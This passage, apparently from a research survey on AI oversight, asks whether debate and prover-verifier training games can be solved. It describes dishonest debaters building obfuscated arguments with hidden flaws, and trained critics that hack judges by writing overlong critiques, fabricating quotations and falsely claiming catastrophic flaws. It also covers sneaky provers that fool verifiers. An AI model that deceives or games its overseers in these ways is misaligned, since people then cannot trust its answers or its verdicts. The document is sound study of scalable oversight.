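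Even cooperating debaters are very sensitive to errors by the judge. For every d, there is a set of judges for which k wrong verdicts cause on the order of k·d mistakes, and a randomised strategy keeps the expected number below 16kd for any set. In the proof of the lower bound, at most one of 4d arguments can convince the judge that the answer is "yes", and the debaters must find it by trying them. If the judge wrongly rejects it the first k times, they must keep retrying all the arguments. With d = 100 and ten wrong verdicts, the debaters make on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels, ten wrong labels in a comparable problem add only about 40 mistakes, ignoring constants.

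Random errors can also do harm. In another example, one of the four possible combinations of arguments misleads the judge on each question. If the judge is also wrong in a random third of rounds, the verdict matches the truth with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts then carry no information, and the debaters are wrong on half the questions whatever learning method they use. The k·d lower bound depends on errors occurring where they do the most damage. Debate training could produce such errors, because debaters learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

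## Whether oversight games are hard instances

Some features of oversight games could make them hard. A capable judge's payoffs can encode any efficient computation, cryptography supplies problems whose typical instances are hard, and a debater who is rewarded for winning may steer towards hard cases. The last is the most serious worry because, even though developers rarely choose questions for being intractable, a dishonest debater can argue about them in ways that lead to hard cases.

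### Payoffs that encode computation

A judge with a suitable scoring rule can reproduce the functions in the hardness proofs. Suppose Alice and Bob are networks that each answer a list of yes-or-no questions. They draw every answer independently, and each weight is the probability of answering "yes" to one question. The judge gives Bob a fixed number of points, positive or negative, for certain "yes" answers and for certain pairs of them. Because the answers are independent, the probability that both answers in a pair are "yes" is the product of two weights. Bob's average payoff is therefore a sum of single weights and products of two different weights, each multiplied by a constant.

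This is the simple quadratic form for which Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness, so stationary points can be hard to find in the worst case even when the judge only adds up points.

The scoring rules that make training hard contain an encoded End-of-the-Line instance, which a developer would have no reason to include. The hardness also depends on how the networks are parameterized. If their weights were logits instead of probabilities, both networks could pass the stationarity test under any scoring rule by being very confident. Debates can therefore encode hard problems, but training on questions about code or physics doesn't necessarily produce them.

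A developer can't avoid the problem by choosing a judge too simple to encode hard computations, because such a judge would be little help on hard questions. The theorem that optimal debate can decide every problem in PSPACE depends on the judge's ability to encode such computations. Whether a particular oversight game is hard depends on which computations the training questions and the debaters' arguments bring into the payoff.

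### Problems that are hard on average

This reply would be stronger if hard functions were rare, but hard instances in PPAD need not be. In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium*, Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen (2015) described an efficient way to generate random End-of-the-Line instances. Under two cryptographic assumptions, every efficient algorithm almost always fails to solve them.

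Each point in their network is a pair (i, σ), where i is a number from 1 to a very large T and σ is a signature. A pseudorandom function, whose values look random to anyone without its key, determines the correct signature for each i. If a point has the correct signature, the successor program returns i + 1 with the correct signature for i + 1. It returns every other point unchanged. The network therefore contains a single line, from 1 to T, and a solver who can only run the program has to collect the signatures one by one.

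However, a solver can also read the program, which contains the key. Bitansky and his co-authors therefore scrambled it with indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes the scrambled versions of any two equally long programs with the same behaviour impossible to tell apart efficiently. They also assumed that there are one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) that never give two inputs the same output. End-of-the-Line also needs a program that computes the previous point, and returning earlier signatures directly would have undermined the proof. They instead made the walk reversible by having each point of the new line store a few points of the old one. Storing t points is enough to reach position 2ᵗ − 1.

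Later work replaced obfuscation with more standard assumptions. *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring*, by Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues, uses a chain in which each step squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by N, the product of two primes. For N = 77 and a start of 3, the chain runs 3, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on. The result of 100 squarings is the remainder of 3 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip ahead by replacing the exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 16, and 3¹⁶ leaves a remainder of 25 after division by 77. When N has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a shortcut that works without the primes.

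Each point also comes with a short proof that it is the right one. These proofs are secure assuming that learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from slightly noisy linear equations, is hard. The resulting instances stay hard even for a solver who sees all the random choices used to generate them.

*Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) combines LWE with a different assumption, about the average-case hardness of long computations that use limited memory. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists these results and a 2026 result that starts from a lattice problem and does not need public-key encryption.

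*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, November 2026) proved average-case hardness without any unproven assumption, but in an idealised setting where everyone can query the same random function. Any solver that makes polynomially many queries has a negligible chance of success. Researchers don't know whether a well-studied cryptographic assumption can replace the random function, or whether one-way functions alone would make PPAD hard, even in the worst case.

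These results carry over to min-max problems. The reductions run in polynomial time, so they turn a hard distribution of End-of-the-Line instances into a hard distribution of smooth functions on a box. Under the same assumptions, every efficient method fails on almost all functions drawn from this distribution.

Natural questions do not look much like samples from these distributions. A question about a bridge design or a medical trial does not contain a chain of signatures that someone built to have no shortcut. Some training questions might contain something similar, such as one about the output of a program that applies a cryptographic hash a billion times. But the hard computation is then in the question, not in how the payoff depends on the weights. Networks that can't do the computation would answer such questions badly, and training could still settle. For training itself to be a typical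 hard instance, the slopes of f in the weights would have to encode something like the scrambled line. It seems no one has proved that any realistic distribution of debates has this property, or that debates avoid it.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Even when the questions are ordinary, the arguments about them can be hard to check, because the debaters write the arguments. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that, in experiments with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can feasibly find the flawed step. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being the bad one.

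Their method for constructing such arguments doesn't require the dishonest debater to know where the flaw is. The debater picks a subclaim that would support the answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that subclaim with another chosen in the same way, and so on. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false premises to defend almost anything. Barnes and Christiano thought this could be done for all the physics questions they were studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string.

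Judging is difficult because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In the honest arguments the researchers mapped out, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

Factoring gives a cleaner example. Let x be a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes of equal length. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that x is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors efficiently. Alice claims that x is prime. The smaller factor is below √x, so there are up to 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates. Alice says that neither half of this range contains a factor. Bob picks a half to dispute, she divides it again, and after about 1,024 rounds they reach a single number that the judge can test. Bob could factor x if he could reliably pick the half containing the factor.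 If he guesses each time, his chance of ending at the factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. An honest debater might persuade the judge that a flaw in a proof of the primality test would be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find a flaw is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They saw no similar way to discredit the physics arguments.

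The problem removes much of debate's theoretical advantage. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust conclusions only about problems in MA, rather than about every problem in PSPACE. MA is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can check.

### From one debate to the search for weights

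How hard a debate is to play does not determine how hard it is to train. The scoring game with yes-or-no items is trivial to play but can be hard to train. The factoring debate is hard for Bob to play no matter how well training works.

Obfuscation can still affect training. If no feasible Bob can refute Alice's obfuscated arguments, the equilibrium among feasible networks may be dishonest, in which case a better algorithm for finding equilibria would only reach it sooner.

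Obfuscation can also leave Bob with almost no training signal. If each claim splits into q subclaims, the argument has d levels, and a single step at the bottom is false, a Bob who chooses at random reaches that step in one of every qᵈ debates. With q = 10 and d = 10, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculation implies that he would catch a flaw about once in ten billion debates. Until he does, his rewards contain no information about where flaws tend to be, much as the gradients in the parity experiments contained almost none about the hidden subset. So a hard debate can become a hard training problem even if nothing in the judge's rules resembles the min-max constructions.

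### Writing out the argument, or estimating it

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, avoids obfuscation by not using recursion. Alice writes out the full argument in steps small enough for the judge to check. Bob points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that one. Alice can't successfully deny that x has factors, because she would have to write out up to 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions.

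The drawback is that honest arguments must also be written out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-checkable form of a computation can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. An expert programmer may see at a glance that a function is correct, but documentation that answers every possible objection could fill many volumes.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but changes Bob's task. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Let ρ be a stability parameter, explained below, and let r = 1/ρ. For an argument with d levels, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues works as follows:

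1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability p that the correct answer is "yes". The protocol draws a "yes" or "no" with Bob's probability and pays Alice r^(d+1) if it matches her answer.
2. In round k, which counts down from d to 1, Alice sets a to −1, 0 or 1 to say that p is too high, about right or too low. She splits the current claim into q subclaims, and everyone knows the rule by which their truth values determine the claim.
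3. Bob gives a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of truth values. The protocol draws one combination and applies the rule, which gives a verdict v of 0 or 1. Alice receives rᵏ · a · (v − p).
4. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round. Bob's overall probability for that subclaim becomes the new p.
5. At the end, Alice again says whether p is too high or too low. The judge decides the remaining claim, and Alice receives a · (v − p), where v is now the judge's verdict.

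Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. She earns money only by predicting the direction of his errors, so obfuscation stops helping her. In the factoring example with q intervals, Bob can say that x certainly has a factor and that it is equally likely to be in any interval. Alice can't tell which interval contains it either, so she almost always picks one without a factor. Bob's estimate for that interval is off by only 1/q, and if she obfuscates again, his next estimate is off by only 1/q².

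### The stability condition

Bob could misuse this freedom against an honest Alice by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. The stability condition limits how much these doubts can affect the verdict. A claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the verdict on the claim is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them support it, a quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. If a claim instead requires all q subclaims to be true, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is then off by only 1/q on each subclaim, but his answers make the whole claim false every time, so ρ = q. Mathematical proofs have this form.

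The definition of stability changed in July 2026, when the paper's three new authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem. It now limits changes in marginal probabilities, the overall chance that each subclaim is true, instead of changes in conditional probabilities. The two kinds of probability can differ greatly. Suppose four subclaims are true and all are needed, and Bob says exactly one is false. His marginal probability for each is 3/4, an error of only 1/4, but his conditional probability for the fourth, given that the first three are true, is 0. Only a marginal probability carries over to the next round of the corrected protocol, so the condition has to cover cases like this one.

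### What the theorem guarantees

The completeness half of the theorem applies when, on most questions, Alice, the prover, has a stable way to split up the claims and can answer every subclaim correctly. By answering honestly, she can then secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on those questions, however much computation Bob uses.

For example, let ρ = 2 and d = 1, so r = 1/2. The correct answer is "yes" and Alice says so. Against an honest Bob she earns 0.25. If he gives "yes" a probability of only 0.6, her opening reward falls to 0.15 on average, and she says that his estimate is too low. Bob can then switch to accurate probabilities for the subclaims, and she earns 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. Or he can stay consistent with his 0.6, but stability then forces him to be wrong by at least 0.2 on some subclaim. She picks that one and earns at least 0.2 when the judge decides it. Either way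 her total is at least 0.35, more than the 0.25 she earns against an honest Bob, so Bob does worse by lying.

Later rewards must be larger so that catching Bob outweighs everything Alice lost earlier, which makes the guaranteed payoff shrink quickly with depth. With ρ = 2 and d = 10, the guaranteed payoff is 1/2¹¹ = 1/2048.

Soundness is the half that limits a dishonest prover. If Alice answers a share P of the questions correctly, some estimator can hold her average payoff to at most

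P/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a tolerance. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. When Alice has only an unstable argument for a correct answer, the protocol rejects it, because it can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems that predates the correction, says that most practical computations have at least one unstable point. An early misreading of the problem, for instance, could ruin everything that follows.

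The estimator is efficient in theory but may be very large. For questions of length n, the proof gives a circuit of size on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

and each gate may run Alice's strategy. The factor q · 2^(3q) arises because Bob has to handle all 2^q combinations. It is 128 at q = 2, about 164,000 at q = 5 and about 10¹⁰ at q = 10. The tolerance is expensive too. With ρ = 2 and d = 10, an Alice who is right 90% of the time falls short of a perfect one by only 0.1/2048, or about 0.00005, so η must be smaller still. Suppose that η is a hundredth of the honest payoff, with q = 10 and ρ = 2. Even ignoring constants and n, the bound on Bob's circuit is then larger than the 10ᵈ leaves of the whole argument until d reaches about 45. A trained estimator might need far less, but the theorem does not promise it.

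Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that at every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 95% for ε = 0.01. But with ρ = 2 and d = 10, that 95% result requires that Alice's ability to answer the subclaims and the stability of her arguments each fail on only about 5 questions in a million, and that the equilibrium be accurate to within about 0.000005.

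If depth grows with the logarithm of the question's length, the required tolerance shrinks polynomially with that length. The exponential query bound for min-max problems also assumes a polynomially shrinking tolerance, although there it shrinks with the number of weights. Debate theory therefore can't simply rely on a fixed tolerance to make the problem easy.

### Gradient descent that nobody can run

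The soundness proof constructs Bob by online gradient descent, but this is not a training method. Alice's strategy is fixed, and Bob starts by giving all 2^q combinations equal probability. A test is a small circuit that can consult Alice's strategy. If some test can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the true answers with an average advantage of at least δ, the procedure shifts his probabilities in the direction the test indicates. It then looks for another test that can still distinguish them.

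Each test defines a loss that is convex in Bob's probabilities, so the standard regret bound for online gradient descent applies. It follows that Bob needs at most 9 · 2^q/δ² corrections, or 3,600 for q = 2 and δ = 0.1. After the last correction, neither Alice nor any test of this kind can exploit Bob's errors. The finished estimator is a circuit that replays the corrections, so the limit on their number also limits its size.

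Each correction compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, which can take exponential computation to obtain, so the authors say the algorithm "cannot be run". AISI thinks an exponential-time step is probably necessary but has no proof. The construction also does not use network weights, so its convexity does not help a developer who has to train Bob as a network.

Even so, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria can train the debaters. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to a best response. The soundness theorem does not show whether such methods converge for neural networks, which is the question the min-max theorems raise.

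### A protocol with a prescribed opponent

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol for the same class of stable problems that gives Bob an explicit strategy. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob first checks how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The judge decides the last subclaim reached.

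The probabilities come from a linear program. Bob gives the subclaims weights with the smallest possible sum such that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest ρ for which the claim is stable.

For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to change the result, so Bob gives each a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If the claim is false, a random choice among the 66 picks a false subclaim at least about 26% of the time. If Alice says that only 50 papers support it, a single error would overturn the majority, so each gets a weight of 1. The total is then 50, and she would lose under a limit of 4.

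If her original answer is wrong, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each run. For ρ = 2 and d = 10, this is 1/1024, and about 4,700 runs are enough for Bob to catch her with 99% probability. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that consults the judge only through questions can do much better on such an argument. A checker with a 1% error rate needs at least 0.98 · ρᵈ judgments, or about 1,000 here.

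These guarantees hold for each question, whereas soundness in prover-estimator debate holds only on average over a distribution of questions. They also do not require Bob to tailor his strategy to Alice's. In a single run, Bob could do better against an Alice who always hid the flaw in the same place. With enough repetitions, however, an honest Alice always wins and an honest Bob almost always beats a false answer. Honesty is then essentially a dominant strategy, because neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by doing anything else. Li and colleagues say that training is much more stable and tractable for dominant-strategy equilibria than for Stackelberg ones, but they cite no experiments.

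Because Bob's strategy is explicit, a developer could run Bob as a fixed program and train only Alice. Her training would then be an ordinary one-player optimisation problem, and the min-max theorems would not apply. This requires an exact rule, agreed in advance, by which the subclaims determine the claim. Arguments in ordinary language seldom have such a rule, and if a learned model had to supply it or judge whether it was valid, that model could become another target for Alice to exploit.

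### Strategies that exist but are hard to learn

Learning theory has a precise example of a small circuit that exists but is hard to find. Take two primes that each leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, such as 5 and 11, whose product is 55. Anyone can cube a number and take the remainder after division by 55. For 7, this gives 13. Someone who knows the primes can work out that raising 13 to the 27th power and taking the remainder again gives back 7. With large primes, a small circuit that contains the secret exponent can undo the cubing, but nobody knows how to find that exponent efficiently from the product alone.

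Examples do not help, because a learner could produce them itself by cubing random numbers, so an efficient learning algorithm would break the cipher. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that, if factoring such numbers is hard on average, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all functions computed by small formulas of logarithmic depth. This result applies to every learning method, including gradient descent, and to every way of representing the answer.

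Bob's estimator in prover-estimator debate could have the same problem. Its circuit contains corrections that depend on the true answers, but in training Bob sees only the judge's verdicts on the final claims and his rewards for consistency. His task may still be easier than learning a cipher, because he only has to give probabilities that Alice can't exploit, not find the truth. In the factoring example, equal probabilities are enough. He would have more trouble if Alice had learned a pattern in where her arguments fail that he had not learned in training.

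Running Bob as a program solves his half of the problem, but Alice still has to learn her strategy. The completeness theorem of Li and colleagues assumes that Alice can already produce a stable argument and answer its subclaims. If all the arguments she tries early in training are too sensitive, she loses every debate whether or not her answer is correct. Her rewards then don't favor correct answers, even though her network may be able to represent an honest strategy that always wins.

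## What trained adversarial games have shown

Theory has not established whether realistic oversight games are hard to train, so experiments matter. For each training run, we can ask whether the players became good at the task, whether training converged, and whether it converged near an equilibrium. Older games from outside oversight research show that the answers can differ widely.

### Image generators, poker and Go

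By the late 2010s, GANs could produce realistic images despite their unstable training. In 2020, Berard and colleagues found that this training often approached a stationary point, the kind of point that no efficient method can find in every game. The generator's loss still curved downwards in some directions there, so the generator could have reduced its loss with a small change. These points were therefore not local Nash equilibria, but the images were good, which showed that good results did not require a true equilibrium. Most image generation has since moved to diffusion models, which train one network on a fixed loss.

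Some poker programs have come very close to equilibrium. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues used a version of counterfactual regret minimization to solve two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. A perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand from their program. But the method stored values for more than ten trillion decision points, and even a short debate has vastly more. No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, was also too large for it. In 2017, Lisý and Bowling showed that several leading no-limit programs would lose more to a worst-case opponent than they would by folding every hand.

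The clearest warning about self-play comes from Go. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is stronger than any human. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mostly by luring it into misjudging the safety of a large ring of stones. Human amateurs could easily beat this opponent. No opponent could win much more than half its games against an equilibrium strategy. In a 2024 follow-up, newly trained opponents beat all three defences tested: training on positions from the attack, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different network architecture.

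A debater could have the same kind of blind spot. If Bob reliably missed one type of flaw, Alice could learn to exploit that, but the blind spot wouldn't show up in their self-play record if she hadn't yet found it.

### Prover-verifier games on small problems

Anil and colleagues compared eight orders of play. Only three have reliable proof-checking schemes as equilibria, and in all three the verifier commits to a strategy before it sees the problem. A verifier that picks its strategy after seeing the problem can choose to always give that problem's answer, so it does not need a prover.

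One game is small enough to analyse whether gradient descent finds these equilibria. The input is 0 or 1, and the verifier must guess it from a single token sent by the prover, who always wants the guess to be 1. The prover cannot send token 1 when the input is 0, or token 0 when the input is 1, but can otherwise send any token. A reliable verifier therefore answers 1 only when it receives token 1. Gradient descent converges to the equilibrium when the players choose simultaneously. For the two orders in which the verifier leads, the proof covers only starting points near the equilibrium. The players adjust their probabilities directly, which avoids the flat regions that logits create, so the result may not carry over to networks.

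They also trained networks on two algorithmic tasks, including the hidden plus sign, then froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to fool it, much as the Go researchers attacked a frozen KataGo. The verifier's rule withstood the attack, whereas verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. This is good evidence that the verifier was close to an equilibrium strategy, but the problems were far simpler than those that need oversight.

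Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that the match between equilibria and reliable schemes fails if the players may use more strategies than Anil and colleagues allowed. They propose a game in which the verifier can question the prover over several rounds. The game's approximate equilibria with the verifier as leader are exactly the valid proof systems, provided that the players' losses depend on the verifier's worst-case error instead of its average error.

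The researchers tested several protocols on graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels. The graphs had about ten points, and the researchers limited the verifier so that it could not solve the task alone. With their protocol, the verifier learned to answer almost perfectly. Its accuracy did not improve under debate, the single-message game of Anil and colleagues, or a version with two provers.

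The researchers attribute the difference to the rules. A verifier that can ask questions can simply pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. It cannot ask in the single-message game, and this method is harder to learn with two provers. The same task can therefore be easy or hard to train depending on the protocol, so neither result is much evidence about oversight games in general.

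### Prover-verifier games with language models

Hammond and Adam-Day also trained GPT-4o provers and GPT-4o-mini verifiers to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs were correct human solutions, and a model had inserted a subtle bug into the other half, typically by changing about seven characters. In each of eight training rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the original models on the successful exchanges from all earlier rounds.

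Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone, and the two in which the verifier asks questions gained the most, around 11%. To approximate the worst case, the researchers ran each test problem ten times and counted the problems the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols also did much better than the lone verifier on this measure. But ten runs against the trained prover do not show how well the verifier would do against a new prover trained to deceive it.

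In this experiment, the debate verifier accepted too few programs, and training made it accept even fewer because the training data included only exchanges where it had guessed correctly. This collapse largely disappeared when the researchers replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true answer, doing so less often as training went on. The worst-case measure improved for every protocol, and debate did particularly well. Someone who saw only the first run might have taken the collapse as a sign that the debate game was intractable.

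Hammond and Adam-Day report that in Kirchner and colleagues' work on school mathematics, the helpful prover also became more accurate and the verifier harder to fool. According to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the helpful prover was still less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, at about 60% compared with 80%. It is hard to say whether training settled, because both players restart from their original weights each round. The best available sign is how much effort the sneaky prover needs to find false solutions that convince the latest verifier.

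In the decoupled game, two rounds of training made the verifier more robust but did not reach the equilibrium that the paper's theorem describes. Translators rewrite a fixed solver's answers for a smaller verifier, and a sneaky translator tries to pass off wrong answers as correct. At equilibrium, no wrong solution would convince the verifier. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions, but it still found them.

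The decoupled game also avoided most of the loss in accuracy. The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly and the honest translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained with roughly the method of Kirchner and colleagues. The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because that prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The researchers did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

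### Debate training with a fixed judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about long texts. Language-model judges answered more accurately when the debaters had trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy. However, the debaters did not choose their answers and, as Kenton and colleagues point out, each had to defend a wrong answer half the time. The experiment therefore shows that training can make debates more informative, but not that it makes models choose correct answers.

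The Gemini experiments of Kenton and colleagues do test that. The debaters received rewards only from the fixed judge, and the researchers used the known answers to measure accuracy on held-out problems. Training against the judge without a critic reached a peak accuracy of 72.6%, debate reached 74.7%, and training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four debate runs with different settings, and there was only one run on the true answers. The reported 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

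More importantly, debate stayed near its best accuracy for many more training steps, whereas accuracy without a critic later fell. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer to use.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether training had settled by playing each saved version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, with versions saved every 5% of the training run. Alice kept improving against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob kept improving against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. In the cycling game f(x, y) = xy, each player's updates keep helping it against the opponent's current position. Continued cycling should therefore have shown up as continued improvement against nearby versions, unless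 the cycles were much shorter than the gap between saved versions.

This is the best evidence so far that debate training with large language models can settle, though the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of the single-player value. It is weaker evidence of an equilibrium, because they report no test in which a new Bob or a new Alice trained against the frozen final network, which is the kind of test that revealed KataGo's weaknesses. The two roles also shared weights, so training could have stopped where improvements to one role damaged the other.

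Another experiment suggests that the judge was a bottleneck. The researchers froze Alice's solutions and trained only Bob, this time using the true answers. Bob learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for doing so himself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Since only one network was learning, min-max dynamics cannot explain the slow progress. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

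### When the critic beats the judge

The successful runs depended on capping Bob's critiques at 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. In their blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think a critic that hacks the judge is the default result of debate training with current models and protocols.

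The limit did not make Bob honest. In some critiques he identified real gaps, but in others he quibbled over the wording of the problem or insisted in capital letters that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and another told him to argue against every solution, but after training he behaved the same way under both because his reward was the same.

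Bob found a strategy that earned a high reward, and a better training method would have found it sooner, so the problem was not a failure of optimisation. It resembles the altered table in which the judge falls for bluffs about correct code. Kenton and colleagues are willing to accept some dishonesty from Bob because developers would deploy only Alice's opening answer. That is reasonable as long as his tricks don't stop the judge from rewarding correct answers, but in the runs without a word limit they apparently did.

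The tricks worked better on a weaker judge, which had to give its verdict without reasoning first and reply in fewer than fifty words. Bob then fabricated quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply to the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge, even though her replies also relied on bold text and accusations.

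*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes other debate runs, in which accuracy in mathematics rose while the debaters learned to hack the judge. The critic attacked every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. Accuracy rose anyway, probably because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, so Kenton and colleagues regard this as an easier setting than their own. The runs still show that Alice's answers can improve even when the judge's individual verdicts become less reliable.

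Kenton and colleagues also told Alice in her prompt to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to about the same peak, so a dishonest starting point did not prevent training from improving it. The researchers acknowledge that this was a mild test. A model that is merely following a prompt presumably still gives some correct answers that training can reinforce, whereas the Alice who makes an honest argument once in a million debates would offer almost nothing to reinforce.

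The researchers could check the answers to all these mathematics problems. The results show that gradient methods could handle these games, but not that they would work on questions where even the experimenters cannot recognise a correct answer, or where a flaw is as hard to find as a factor of a large number. No published run has yet trained debaters on problems built to contain such hidden flaws.

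### A run that barely moved

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the opposite result for prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1 billion parameters on questions about long passages, and two larger models judged the final claims. Over up to 100 rounds, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not translate into equilibria that gradient training can learn.

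They write that the agents converged to degenerate strategies, but their measurements support a narrower conclusion. The KL divergence between the prover and its starting point stayed almost flat, so the prover had barely changed. It was updated only once every five rounds, at most 20 times in the main run, so the run gives little evidence about where longer training would lead.

The game is also an unlikely cause of the estimator's failure. Guan and Hou trained the estimator by ordinary supervised learning, with a label for each subclaim, which should be easier than learning from the rewards in the original protocol. Since the prover hardly changed during training, the estimator was effectively learning against a fixed opponent. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave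 almost every subclaim a probability near one half. Small models, noisy labels and incoherent arguments are enough to explain the result. The result still shows that a protocol with strong theorems can fail before strategic play begins.

### Whether the opponent has to learn

Developers could avoid the min-max theorems by training only Alice, if a fixed critic worked as well as a trained one. The evidence is mixed. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training against frozen critics did no better than training without a critic, and they concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. But they also cite experiments from 2026 that approximated training by sampling many arguments and favouring those the judge scored highly. Adding a critic improved accuracy in those experiments, but optimising the critic added little. Selecting among a model's existing arguments is a weaker form of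 optimisation than reinforcement learning, so it may not have optimised Alice enough to need a stronger critic.

A related game from AI safety allows a cleaner comparison. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained two separate language models simultaneously on the verdicts of a third. The attacker was trained to disguise requests, and the defender was trained to help with harmless requests and steer harmful ones towards safe information. This is not an oversight game in the sense used for debate, because it aims for safe behaviour rather than correct answers.

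Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker when the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. They don't make the game zero-sum, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the Qwen defender on three standard collections of harmful prompts, with one part of the method changed at a time.

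| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

An attacker that learns helped, but most of the improvement remained without one. Having the judge compare two replies worked much better than having it score each one separately, and this choice mattered more than whether the attacker learned. The largest difference came from generating the training attacks and replies with a running average of recent weights, as the full method does, instead of the latest weights. Another training algorithm, which used scores and no averaging, fluctuated and ended with a weaker defender, although Paulus and colleagues say that better tuning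 might have helped it.

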